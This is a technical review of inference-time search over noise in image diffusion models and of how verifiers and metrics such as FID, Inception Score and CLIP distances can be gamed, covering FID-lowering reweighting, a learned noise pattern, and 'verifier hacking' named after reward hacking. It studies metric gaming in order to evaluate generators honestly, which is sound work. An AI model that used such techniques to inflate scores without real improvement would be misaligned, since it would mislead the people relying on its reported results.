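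Unlike a classifier that scores single images, the FID oracle takes the whole set into account, so it can favor variety. If the set already has too many huskies facing the camera, a batch with huskies in profile lowers the FID more than another batch in the same pose. Ma and colleagues suggest that verifiers of this kind could be a more fundamental remedy for lost variety. Their evidence is that the oracle lowers FID, but it would do so whether or not the images became more varied in ways people notice.

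Each metric improved substantially as N grew when its own oracle selected the samples, at every guidance strength the researchers tried (guidance pushes images toward their class label). This is a proof of concept that searching over noises can greatly improve a metric. It gives little evidence about the quality of the pictures, because the researchers report precision and recall only for sets selected by two other verifiers. Any of the three outcomes, from better samples to a gain in the metric alone, would produce the same rising curves. An oracle built on a text-to-image benchmark such as GenEval leaves the same question open, but a proof checker would not, because a correct proof is what the user wants.

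An experiment by Salimans and colleagues gives some reason to expect a real gain from the IS oracle at first. Paid workers found it harder to tell generated images from real ones after a similar selection. However, the experiment used much weaker generators, and it does not show how much of the gain at N = 256 is visible.

### Lowering FID without touching the generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had already used FID to select images in 2022, lowering the FID of StyleGAN2's faces from 5.30 to 1.78. They also checked the selected images by eye and in three other feature spaces, so their experiment is far more informative than the oracle curves.

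The researchers first measured which parts of an image affect FID most. They computed the feature statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more image, and used gradients to measure how strongly each position in that image influenced FID. For faces, the most influential regions were typically outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-V3 responds to objects that do have classes, such as bow ties, seat belts and mortarboards. For pictures of cats, the influential regions matched the animal better, because ImageNet has several cat classes, but they sometimes included other objects, such as a washbasin. As a check, the researchers added noise to the more influential half of each image, which raised FID more than adding noise to the other half.

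They call these poorly fitting classes fringe classes. If FID depends on them, matching how often they occur in the real photographs should lower it, even if the faces stay the same. The simplest test used only each image's most probable class. The researchers labeled 50,000 real images with Inception-V3, used the count in each class as a quota, and discarded generated images whose class quota was already full. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

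A ten percent drop is too small for anyone to judge by eye, so they next tried to match all the features at once. They did this with the sampling weights on 250,000 generated images. The weight $w_i$ of image $i$, with features $f_i$, enters FID through the mean of the generated set,

$$\mu_g(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

and through its covariance, which uses the same weights. Gradient descent took about 100,000 steps, or two days on one graphics card. They drew the final 50,000 images with replacement.

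This procedure changed neither the generator nor any individual image, and it left the set with fewer distinct images. With equal weights, about 4,700 of the 50,000 draws would repeat an image already drawn, and unequal weights produce more repeats. FID still fell by 42% to 72%, as the table shows. The other columns give the change in Fréchet distance computed from the features of other networks, which were not used to choose the weights.

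| Images | FID before and after | Change in FID | ResNet-50 features | SwAV features | CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 5.30 → 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| Cats | 8.25 → 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| Cars | 5.65 → 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| Places | 12.96 → 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% |
| Dogs | 10.25 → 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

(The dog experiment was smaller, with 25,000 candidates and 4,678 real images, which may be why FID fell less.)

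Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe this as exploiting the perceptual null space of FID, the set of changes that alter FID but that people don't perceive. The term comes from linear algebra, where the null space of a map is everything the map sends to zero, and here the map is human perception.

To find out what the null space consists of, they repeated the optimization using only a list of each image's N most probable classes, without the probabilities. They chose weights to match how often these classes occurred together. FID fell steeply even for small N and ended only slightly above its value with the full features. Classes from the middle of the ranking had much less effect. A large part of FID on these datasets therefore depends on which few ImageNet labels a classifier would assign to each image.

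### Why feature spaces trained on ImageNet fall together

An affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) turns the Inception features used to compute FID into class scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The features therefore carry almost the same information as the class predictions. When the researchers chose the weights using class scores instead of features, the FID of the faces still fell by 58%.

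ResNet-50 was trained on the same 1,000 labels as Inception-V3, so its last features also have to separate bow ties from seat belts. If the redrawn set has the right share of bow ties when Inception-V3 classifies it, it will have roughly the right share when ResNet-50 does, and both distances fall. In the notation of the Gaussian example, the labels are part of the shared signal $S$.

SwAV was trained on ImageNet images without their labels, and CLIP was trained on captioned images collected elsewhere. On faces, the distance fell most for ResNet-50, less for SwAV and least for CLIP. On cats, it fell slightly more for CLIP than for SwAV. On every dataset, it fell much more for ResNet-50 than for the other two.

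The simpler method of matching the most probable class gave similar results. On faces, it lowered FID by 11%, the ResNet-50 distance by 9%, and the other two distances by less than 1% each. On Places, the ResNet-50 distance fell slightly more than FID, although the matching used Inception-V3.

Using a metric with a different formula but the same features helps very little against metric gaming. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same Inception features as FID but compares the two sets with a kernel function instead of fitting Gaussians. The weights that lowered the FID of the faces by 66% also lowered KID by 87%, although the optimization never used KID. When samples are selected by Inception features, KID is therefore not an independent check on FID.

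### How much real improvement the checks allow

The checks don't fully establish that the redrawn sets got better FID scores without any real improvement, because each check can rule out only some kinds of improvement.

The researchers saw no clear improvement in random samples, which rules out a large change in the quality of individual images but not a small one. If about a fifth of the faces have flaws and a person compares two grids of 100 images, the flaw rates typically differ by about six percentage points by chance alone, so a real reduction from 20% to 17% would go unnoticed. The researchers also judged the images themselves and did not collect blind ratings.

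Visual inspection is even less useful for judging properties of a whole set. If bow ties are rarer in the generated faces than in the real ones, correcting their share makes the set more faithful to the data. Few people who want realistic faces would care about this improvement. FID should still reflect it, but gives it too much weight.

Flawed faces were about as common among the images with the largest weights as among those with the smallest. This rules out the most obvious benign explanation for the lower FID, that the optimization discarded broken images.

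The fall in the ResNet-50 distance is weak evidence that the pictures improved, because class labels can explain it equally well. The CLIP distance is a much better test if it responds to the kind of quality people see. Otherwise, a 4% fall might only mean that CLIP's features are insensitive to that quality.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues provide a useful control by comparing StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose training relies on feedback from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They set up the two generators to have about the same FID and similar recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and an earlier human study had also rated its faces lower. The CLIP distance was about 40% better for StyleGAN2, consistent with human judgment. A 4% fall is small by comparison, so a large improvement in the redrawn faces is unlikely, although the CLIP check can't rule out improvements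 that CLIP's features also miss.

On Places and on cats, the CLIP distance fell by 11%, which leaves more room for a real gain. Pictures of rooms and streets contain many objects that have ImageNet classes, and a more realistic mix of those objects could modestly improve the set. The researchers allow that the results may have improved "in some minor way". Dividing 11% by 72% would not give the real share of the gain, because distances in different feature spaces are not on the same scale. The evidence fits a much higher score with little improvement better than one with no improvement.

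Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID dependable for detecting failed training runs and following the progress of a single run. They say that comparing two models by FID becomes risky when one is more likely to reproduce the fringe features, as Projected FastGAN probably was by accident. They suspect the same problem when an ImageNet classifier is used in sampling. Selecting images with such a classifier is a clear example, and they recommend confirming any gain with a Fréchet distance computed from the features of a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

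The 66% figure doesn't carry over directly to the FID oracle of Ma and colleagues, because they generated ImageNet classes, not faces. When an image is supposed to show a husky, the class "husky" describes its main subject, so matching Inception's features may involve the dog itself. The closest evidence for ImageNet comes from 2026 work that optimizes Fréchet distance more aggressively.

### Generators trained to lower Fréchet distance

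Yang and colleagues change the generator's parameters by gradient descent to lower the Fréchet distance between its images and the training photographs, rather than selecting samples. Their results therefore show how far the metric can overstate image quality, but are only indirect evidence of what selection would do.

The main obstacle was statistical. A reliable covariance matrix for 2,048 features needs tens of thousands of images, but a training step can handle only about a thousand. Their solution is to keep running averages of the feature statistics over many steps, for example

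$$\mu^{(t)}=\beta\,\mu^{(t-1)}+(1-\beta)\,\mu_{\text{batch}}^{(t)},\qquad \beta=0.999,$$

and to compute gradients only for the newest batch. They applied this to pMF-B, a generator that makes an image in a single pass through its network. With statistics from one batch alone, training worsened its FID from 3.31 to 3.84. With the running averages, FID fell to 0.81, and larger generators reached 0.72.

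Real photographs from ImageNet's validation set have an FID of 1.68 when measured against the training set. The generated pictures have a lower FID, so by this measure they are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. This is possible because FID compares only the means and covariances of one network's features, and the training adjusts exactly those statistics.

To get a broader measurement, Yang and colleagues divide each Fréchet distance by the distance that real validation images have in the same feature space, and average the ratios over six networks:

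$$\mathrm{FDr}^6=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{generated},\text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_i(\text{validation},\text{training})}$$

Real validation images score 1 by definition, and lower is better. The networks are Inception-V3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Some were trained on class labels, some on images alone, and some on images with captions. The next table shows the results of training pMF-B against different networks. None of these runs used CLIP.

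| Images | FID | Inception ratio | ConvNeXt ratio | CLIP ratio | Average over six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pMF-B before the extra training | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Trained against Inception | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| Trained against SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
| Trained against SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

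Training against Inception cut the Inception ratio by 76% and the CLIP ratio by only 10%. The ratio for ConvNeXt, which had also learned ImageNet's labels, fell by 35%, close to the 37% drop for ResNet-50 in the experiment with faces. The agreement between ImageNet networks therefore also appears with pictures of ImageNet's own classes. MAE's ratio fell by 38% although MAE learned without labels, so training on the same photographs may matter as well as training on the same labels.

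Some of the gain was real, since Yang and colleagues found that the Inception-trained generator made better pictures than the original. But the generator with the lowest FID did not make the best pictures. Training against SigLIP2 more than doubled FID, yet objects in the images had better structure. FID can therefore get worse when images improve, and it can also fall without any improvement in the images.

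The six-network average also has weaknesses. Before the extra training, SigLIP2 and CLIP account for two thirds of pMF-B's average because their ratios are much higher than the others. The average also includes networks used as training targets, so part of its fall from 13.70 to 4.20 comes from the spaces that the training optimized directly. Yang and colleagues present the average as a more robust automatic metric than FID, but not as a substitute for human judgment.

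In a blind comparison, seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes between pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same class. They preferred the newly trained generators to the original ones in all three families tested. However, they preferred real photographs to the best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 is less than half that of the photographs. This is the most direct evidence that FID rankings no longer match human preferences at such low values. The generators in this comparison were trained against SigLIP2, Inception and MAE together, so the votes don't show how people would judge generators trained against Inception alone.

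The participants judged only how good the images looked, so their votes don't measure variety. Precision and recall give some indication of it. For the best generator, recall rose from 0.59 to 0.68 during the extra training, while precision fell from 0.80 to 0.77. Lowering a distance between whole sets can evidently increase the variety of the output, at least as these metrics measure it. This is in line with the hope Ma and colleagues expressed for verifiers that score whole sets.

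The researchers also deliberately over-optimized the Inception-based scores of pMF-B, using a learning rate 100 times their usual one. The resulting generator had an IS of 660, almost three times that of real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, better than the original generator's 3.31. But its images had clear artifacts and unnatural colors, and the average over six networks rose to 50.66. During early experiments, the researchers repeatedly saw other versions with an IS between 500 and 900, a good FID and poor images.

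An IS oracle would probably not produce images like these, because it can only select from images that the unchanged generator already makes. Choosing the best of 256 candidates moves the distribution for a class by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 4.55, while gradient descent has no such limit. The stress test therefore shows that images can score well on IS and FID even when they are much worse than those an oracle with a modest N is likely to select.

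### Fréchet hacking

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, use the term Fréchet hacking for training that keeps improving the target distance while the images, or the distances in other feature spaces, stagnate or get worse. They too train generators rather than select samples. In their most striking experiment, however, they froze pMF-B and learned a single noise pattern to add to all of its images, solely to lower FID. The noise is plainly visible, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

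This is stronger evidence than the redrawn faces, which could have been better than the original set in some way that nobody had noticed. Here every picture is visibly worse than its clean counterpart, but the metric improves by 23%. The experiment also uses ImageNet classes, so fringe classes such as bow ties on portraits can't fully explain the null space of FID.

The same thing happens over the course of ordinary training. Gao and colleagues trained another generator, JiT-B, against Inception features. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 its Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while its CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. Yang and colleagues had a similar result for the finished model. Training against Inception alone gave JiT-B an FID of 0.76, but its average over six networks was 22.48, compared with 15.65 for the original model. (The original also had up to 200 network evaluations per image to work with,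 and the new version only one.)

A fixed network leaves the same flaws unpenalized throughout training, so AdvFD adds a network that trains alongside the generator. The two are updated in turn. The generator is updated to lower the Fréchet distance between real and generated images in the feature spaces of both the fixed networks and the added one. The added network is then updated, with the generator held fixed, to maximize that distance in its own feature space, which exposes differences that the fixed networks miss.

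The changing network can increase the Fréchet distance without detecting any new difference between the images, because multiplying all its features by a constant $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have a mean of zero and a covariance close to the identity matrix. When they left this step out, FID rose to 10.69 and the images degraded severely.

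SigLIP2, Inception and MAE serve as training targets, so the evaluation uses the average ratio over the other three networks, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP. For JiT-L, a larger version of JiT-B, this held-out average fell from 5.46 with the fixed networks alone to 3.20 when the changing network was added. For pMF-H, the generator that people liked best in the earlier study, it fell only from 2.69 to 2.50.

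The gain appeared only when the extra network was free to change, so more computing time does not account for it. When JiT-B trained against the fixed networks for as long as AdvFD takes, its FID worsened from 1.00 to 1.71 and the held-out average rose slightly from 8.45 to 8.63. Adding the extra network but keeping it frozen gave an FID of 1.62 and a held-out average of 8.71. Letting it change gave 0.79 and 6.03.

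Those last figures for JiT-B probably overstate the improvement a little. Gao and colleagues compared four weights for the new term and four versions of the changing network, and their main result uses the configuration with the best held-out average in both comparisons. Choosing the best of a few settings by a held-out metric is itself best-of-N selection, and it makes the metric less independent. With so few options the effect should be small, and it can't explain an improvement as large as the one for JiT-L.

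## Experiments with image classifiers as verifiers

Metric oracles are mostly impractical, but people who generate images know what each image should show. Ma and colleagues therefore repeated their ImageNet test with verifiers that take only an image and its intended class as input. The generator was again SiT-XL, with up to 256 candidates per image.

One verifier used a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with features from DINO, a network trained on unlabeled images. A candidate's score was the classifier's raw output for the intended class. The other verifier used CLIP, which can classify images without training on ImageNet's labels. CLIP's text encoder turned descriptions of the class into a vector, and the score was the cosine similarity between that vector and the image's features.

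With both verifiers, Inception Score (IS) kept rising as the search grew, but Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) suddenly began to worsen after a certain amount of search. The researchers computed precision and recall to find out why.

| Metric | Change with more search | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| IS | keeps rising | Inception-V3 becomes more confident about each image, and random labels keep the classes evenly spread |
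| Precision | rises | more of the selected images lie close to real ones in feature space |
| Recall | falls | the selected images cover less of the real variety |
| FID | worsens past some point | the mean and spread of the whole set move away from those of the photographs |

A set of 50,000 images has about 50 for each class. At N = 256, each of those 50 has the highest score in its own batch, and on average it scores higher than 99.6% of the images the generator makes for that class. If the classifier gives higher scores to huskies that face the camera, nearly all 50 husky images will show that pose, which worsens FID but not IS.

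Ma and colleagues named this verifier hacking, after reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system earns a high reward without doing the intended task. Other researchers soon adopted the term. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) treats verifier hacking as a prevalent problem, and *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) lists it among the typical failures at large search budgets.

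The term covers both lost variety and high scores that come from a quirk of the verifier. Ma and colleagues think lost variety had the larger effect on FID. The drop in recall supports this view, although recall can also fall when selection removes only isolated, malformed images.

### Whether the individual images improved

The rise in IS is weak evidence of better images. Inception-V3 and the linear classifier on DINO learned the same 1,000 labels from the same photographs, so they probably share some errors. *Flash-BoN* (2026) warns that scores look artificially strong in the extreme case, where one model is both verifier and evaluator. The overlap here is smaller because DINO learned its features without labels, and smaller still for CLIP, which learned from captions.

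Much the same problem would remain even with a classifier trained on entirely separate data, because IS and the two verifiers all measure how recognizable the intended class is, and a flawed image, such as a husky with five legs, can still be perfectly recognizable.

Rising precision is better evidence, and Ma and colleagues interpret it as a consistent improvement in sample quality. But precision may also share errors with the verifier, because it usually relies on an ImageNet classifier, such as VGG-16 or, in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), Inception-V3.

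Precision is also higher when images are typical. A flawless image of a husky in a rare pose may fall outside the region of real images, while one of a slightly deformed husky in a common pose falls inside it. A classifier tends to be more confident about typical examples, so selecting by its score could raise precision even if the selected images had no fewer flaws.

A generator can also have high precision but produce poor images. In *NoiseRater* (2026), a small ImageNet generator had a precision of 0.725 despite an FID of about 60 or worse. The generators that Yang and colleagues trained against Fréchet distance had a precision of 0.77 at an FID of 0.77. These precisions are surprisingly close given the gap in FID, though the comparison is rough because the two papers may calculate precision differently.

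NoiseRater is a model that scores the random noise used in training an image generator. It selects noise rather than finished images, but its results resemble those of Ma and colleagues. When it picked the best of four noises at each step, precision rose from 0.725 to 0.741 and recall fell from 0.232 to 0.207. With eight noises, recall fell further and FID was worse than with four.

The NoiseRater experiment also included a control in which the generator trained on the lowest-scoring noise. If the scores only traded variety for fidelity, this should have lowered precision and raised recall. Both fell, so the scores contained some information about quality. The same control would take little extra compute for image selection, since the worst of 256 candidates can be kept once all of them have been scored. If recall rose among the worst-scoring images, the classifier would mostly be trading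 variety for typicality.

Some of the gain in the ImageNet experiment is probably real. Most of these runs used no guidance, which makes failed images more common, and a classifier should reject many images whose subject is unrecognizable. Ma and colleagues collected no human ratings for ImageNet, so it is not known how much the images improve between, say, 16 and 256 candidates.

### Rejection sampling before diffusion models

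Researchers had filtered generated images with classifiers well before 2025. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) used the trained discriminator from a generative adversarial network (GAN) to decide which generated images to keep. In a GAN, a generator trains against the discriminator, a second network that estimates whether an image is real.

Let $p_d(x)$ be the probability density of an image among real photographs and $p_g(x)$ its density among generated ones. A perfect discriminator would output

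$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_d(x)}{p_d(x)+p_g(x)}$$

from which the ratio $p_d(x)/p_g(x)$ follows directly. The sampler keeps each image with probability

$$\frac{p_d(x)}{M\,p_g(x)}$$

where $M$ is the largest value the ratio takes. The images that remain then have a density proportional to $p_g\times p_d/p_g=p_d$, so they follow the real distribution exactly.

Suppose half of a generator's huskies face the camera, but only a third of real ones do. The ratio of real to generated frequency is 2/3 for huskies that face the camera and 4/3 for the others, so the sampler keeps half of the huskies that face the camera and all of the others. A third of the remaining huskies then face the camera, which matches the real share. Best-of-8 selection with the same perfect scores would keep a husky facing the camera only if all eight candidates did, which happens 0.4% of the time. Always taking the highest score can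 therefore eliminate variety even when the verifier makes no errors. Azadi and colleagues reject a fixed cutoff because it would similarly remove every image type that the generator makes somewhat too often.

In practice, the discriminator is imperfect and the largest ratio can be enormous. Without adjustment, 98.9% of the images had less than a one in 10,000 chance of being kept. The researchers therefore shifted the scores so that an image at the 80th percentile had a 50% chance of being kept. On ImageNet, the filter raised the IS of their best generator from 62.36 to 76.08 and lowered FID from 14.79 to 13.57.

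They checked variety only in a toy problem, where the generator had to produce points from 25 separate clusters. The share of points close enough to a cluster rose from 70% to 90%, and the generator still reached 24.8 clusters on average. On ImageNet, FID and IS improved together, unlike in the later stages of Ma and colleagues' search. The acceptance rule may explain part of this difference, but the filter was also much milder, keeping at least one image in ten, compared with one in 256 in Ma and colleagues' search.

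*Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) is closer to the later diffusion experiments. Its filter scores each image by the probability an ImageNet classifier assigns to the correct class, on the assumption that images closer to real data are more likely to be classified correctly. The paper presents this as a way to trade variety for quality.

*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) reports a less favorable tradeoff for text. Filtering sentences with a discriminator, which was expected to raise quality but reduce diversity as usual, didn't give the models a better combination of the two than they already had. The paper advises against using this filtering to get high-quality samples.

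### Searching near the starting noise

Ma and colleagues partly blamed random search for the loss of variety, because it can take a winner from anywhere in the space of noises. They proposed two methods that make smaller changes. The simpler one, zero-order search, works as follows:

1. Draw one random noise as the starting point, called the pivot.
2. Draw N other noises at a fixed distance $\lambda$ from the pivot.
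3. Generate an image from each of them and score it with the verifier.
4. Make the best noise the new pivot and repeat.

The name means that the method uses only scores, not gradients. Each image in the final set has its own random pivot. If one pivot leads to a husky in profile, nearby noises will usually lead to similar pictures, so the search may find a better-drawn husky in profile before it finds one facing the camera. The final noises stay spread out because the pivots were spread out.

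With DINO as the verifier, zero-order search somewhat reduced the FID problem while IS continued to rise. Using more than about four neighbors per round made little difference. A version that follows the verifier's gradient back through the whole sampling process improved faster at first, but it had no significant advantage at equal compute because each round required about three times as much.

The step size $\lambda$ matters more. The largest of the three settings gave the highest IS, but its FID began to worsen after about 1,000 function evaluations, or roughly ten rounds with two neighbors. Large steps let every search leave its starting region and reach the same high-scoring images, much as random search does.

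Local search can also overshoot, even if it takes small steps. In the one-feature example, the generator starts half a unit too low, so moving every image up by half a unit would bring the Fréchet distance to zero and keep the spread unchanged. Moving every image up by 1.77 units, the average shift under best-of-16 selection, would also preserve the spread, but the mean would be too high and the distance would be 1.6, nearly as bad as the 1.8 after that selection.

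Part of the advantage may come from less effective search. With the same compute, a method that reaches lower verifier scores will also worsen FID less. It would be fairer to compare the two methods' FID at the same IS or verifier score.

Ma and colleagues also used different search methods for the two metrics when they compared generators of different sizes, because zero-order search worked best for FID and random search worked best for IS. With a limited budget, the mid-sized SiT-L with search did better than the larger SiT-XL, but the best FID and IS curves came from different sets of images.

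### Searching over paths

The second method, search over paths, selects among partly finished images. It starts with N samples of pure noise and removes most of the noise from each. It then makes M copies of each partly finished image, adds fresh noise to every copy, removes slightly more noise than it added, and keeps the N best candidates. This repeats until the images are clean, and the verifier then picks one. Verifiers are designed to score clean images, so during the search they score the network's current estimate of the finished image.

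Like zero-order search, this method reduced the FID problem to some extent. However, Stecklov, El Rimawi-Fine and Blanchette (2025), in *Inference-Time Compute Scaling for Flow Matching*, question whether the search is really local. In Ma and colleagues' settings, it starts at a noise level of 0.11, rises to 0.89, and then falls to 0.08. Each round therefore erases most of the previous picture, and Stecklov and colleagues argue that the method is effectively best-of-N selection. If they are right, its better FID may come from making several small selections instead of one large one.

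Their own method, noise search, saves the intermediate states of the winning image. The first round starts from pure noise, and each of the eight later rounds restarts from a later point on the saved path, up to 95% of the way to the finished image, so each can change less of the picture than the one before. They tested it on SiT-XL with a computing factor of up to eight. With Inception's confidence as the verifier, noise search beat random search on IS but did not meaningfully improve FID. With DINO's classifier as the verifier, FID fell and DINO's accuracy came close to 100%.

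The DINO accuracy is not an independent result, because DINO was also the verifier. The FID values are unreliable too, because they come from only 1,024 images. The lower FID still fits Ma and colleagues' results, in which the damage appeared only after more search.

### Verifiers that need no class label

Ma and colleagues also found a verifier that needs no label. Partway through sampling, at a noise level of 0.4, the generator can already estimate the finished image. They scored each sample by the cosine similarity between the DINO or CLIP features of this estimate and those of the finished image, which is high when the remaining steps change little. On ImageNet, this similarity correlated strongly with the class scores from the same DINO or CLIP model, and selecting by it also improved the results as the search grew.

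Ma and colleagues call these verifiers self-supervised and suggest them for cases such as medical images, where labels may be scarce. Removing the label doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because the similarity works as a substitute by tracking the class scores and so may favor the same images. It may also favor simple pictures, since one object on a plain background probably changes less during the last steps than a crowded street. They report precision and recall only for the class scores, so the effect of selecting by similarity on variety is unknown.

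The method had little effect on FLUX.1-dev, the text-to-image model. After 16 search iterations, the average score from the preference model ImageReward was 1.02 to 1.04, up from 0.97 without search. The aesthetic score and CLIPScore stayed the same or fell slightly. The similarity also correlated much less with CLIPScore than it had with class scores on ImageNet. One reason is that a stable sampling path contains no information about whether the picture matches its prompt.

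Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, instead trained a verifier for one specific failure. They adapted FLUX.1-dev to generate infrared images using 1,000 images from KAIST, a collection of street scenes photographed from a vehicle, but many of its outputs looked like ordinary grayscale photographs. They therefore trained CLIP to distinguish infrared from grayscale images, and scored each candidate by its similarity to an infrared caption minus its similarity to a grayscale caption.

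| Method | Function evaluations | Verifier score (×10) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 28 | 0.1187 | 74.58 |
| Random search | 336 | 0.6010 | 66.74 |
| Zero-order search | 336 | 0.4214 | 69.15 |

Random search gave the better FID here, unlike in the later stages of the ImageNet experiment. The budget allowed only 12 candidates per image, and the generator's output was initially far from the real data, so selecting strongly for infrared images was unlikely to overshoot.

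The improvement is plausible because the verifier targets a visible flaw. In one example from the paper, standard CLIP preferred the less realistic of two generated images, and the retrained version ranked them correctly. However, the verifier was trained on KAIST's training images, and FID compared the results with KAIST's test images, so some of the gain could come from matching the look of that dataset rather than from more accurate heat patterns. FID also relies on Inception-V3, which was trained on ordinary photographs, so its features may miss thermal errors. The synthetic images are meant for training systems such as pedestrian detectors, and testing a detector trained on them would have been more informative than FID. Horstmann and colleagues report neither that test nor human ratings.

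### When FID worsens but images improve

A rise in FID after selection doesn't prove that the verifier was gamed, because FID depends on a balance between fidelity and variety. *DiverseVAR* (2025) shows this in an experiment that adds noise to an ImageNet generator's class information to increase variety, then refines the images to repair some of the damage.

| Version | FID | Precision | Recall |
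|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 10.58 | 0.877 | 0.543 |
| With noise in the class information | 10.36 | 0.674 | 0.758 |
| With noise and refinement | 5.56 | 0.795 | 0.693 |

The first two versions have almost the same FID, although one has much higher precision and the other much higher recall. The third has nearly half the FID of the original but lower precision. Selection by a classifier instead raises precision and lowers recall, so FID could worsen even if every selected image were better than the one it replaced.

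Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, analyze a case where this seems to happen. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate images from the captions of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. As they raised the number of sampling steps from 15 to 50, the ImageReward score went up, but FID got worse. More steps also reduce the numerical error in each image, which is another reason to believe that the individual images improved.

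To find the cause, they split the Fréchet distance into contributions from different directions in feature space. The distance is the average squared movement needed to turn the Gaussian of the real features into that of the generated ones in the cheapest way. If $T(x)$ is the point to which a real feature vector $x$ moves, the contribution of a direction $w$ of length one is

$$\mathrm{FD}(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top(x-T(x)))^2\big]$$

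For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these contributions add up to the full distance.

At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. To interpret this direction, Lee and Kim used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 concepts, such as brightness or the presence of animals, and looked for the concepts whose directions best reproduced it. The main concept was simple composition, meaning a single clear subject instead of a cluttered scene. The generated images were simpler than the photographs on average, and became simpler with more steps. This one direction accounted for two thirds of the increase in FID.

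The name fits only loosely, because the direction for simple composition accounted for about two fifths of the increase when Lee and Kim measured it by itself. ImageReward might also favor simple pictures, in which case some of the rise in its score would have the same cause as the rise in FID.

The choice of real photographs also affected the result. The test was repeated with six collections, each time with images generated from that collection's own captions. More steps changed the average features in a similar direction for all six, but FID got worse for COCO, Flickr and ImageNet, improved for two collections of faces, and hardly changed for a collection of images chosen for their visual appeal.

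These experiments varied the number of steps and did not select samples, but the same analysis would apply to Ma and colleagues' selected images. Each direction contributes to FID through a difference in means and a difference in covariances. If the rise in FID came mostly from the covariances, that would support their explanation that variety was lost. If it came from a shift in the mean toward simple pictures of one object, the classifier may have selected images that many users would prefer, even though they resemble the photographs less.

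## Experiments with perceptual and preference scores as verifiers

A text-to-image model has to follow a whole prompt, so a classifier's confidence in one label is a poor measure of its images. The usual verifiers are scores fitted to captions or to people's opinions of images, and each covers only part of what people want. Researchers therefore test them by cross-scoring, which means selecting images with one score and then reporting all the others. The score used for selection is almost certain to rise because it acts as a metric oracle, while the others serve as held-out metrics that show what else changed.

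Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev to generate 96 candidate images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts. They selected among the candidates using the LAION aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward separately, and also using an ensemble of the three, which averaged ranks because the scores have different scales. They then used Gemini 1.5 Flash to grade the selected images.

| Verifier | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini grade |
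|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Ensemble | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

In the ensemble's row only the Gemini grade is held out, because the other three columns are the ensemble's own parts.

### Overfitting or better pictures

Selecting samples by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore lowered the other score, which Ma and colleagues attribute to verifier hacking. Selecting by aesthetic score favors stylized pictures, which can stray from the prompt, while selecting by CLIPScore favors agreement with the prompt over visual appeal. The Gemini grade still rose by almost two points in both cases, which suggests that the pictures improved overall.

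Ma and colleagues also explain that selection does limited damage because it can only pick from images that the unchanged generator makes. By contrast, when Clark and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned a generator on aesthetic or CLIP rewards, its output collapsed onto a single kind of high-scoring image. Ma and colleagues report that selecting on one score lowered the other by only about 2%.

That percentage understates the trade-off, because selection can't change these scores by anything close to 100%. Selecting for CLIPScore itself adds only 0.11, so a loss of 0.02 is nearly a fifth of the possible gain. The loss of 0.11 in aesthetic score is also nearly a fifth of the 0.59 that selection can add.

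Results from the two gentler search methods support the more favorable reading, because at 96 candidates a higher verifier score still went with a higher Gemini grade. Zero-order search and search over paths scored slightly lower than random search on the verifier used for selection. Random search also had the highest grade with all four verifiers, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Its grade should have been lower if it had mostly been exploiting the verifiers' errors.

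These results depend on the grader, a model that Ma and colleagues call an effective surrogate for human preferences because of its broad training and the five aspects it covers. Only one of those aspects is accuracy to the prompt, so a more original picture can get a higher average score even if it follows the prompt less closely.

Something like this may have happened when they compared FLUX.1-dev with PixArt-Σ, a smaller generator. PixArt-Σ used ensemble selection and about 6% of the computing that FLUX.1-dev needs for one image. It had a lower CLIPScore (0.68 against 0.71) and a much lower ImageReward (0.70 against 0.97), both of which take the prompt into account. Yet its aesthetic score was higher (5.94 against 5.79), and so was its Gemini grade (84.67 against 84.29). It is unknown whether people would agree with Gemini about those pictures.

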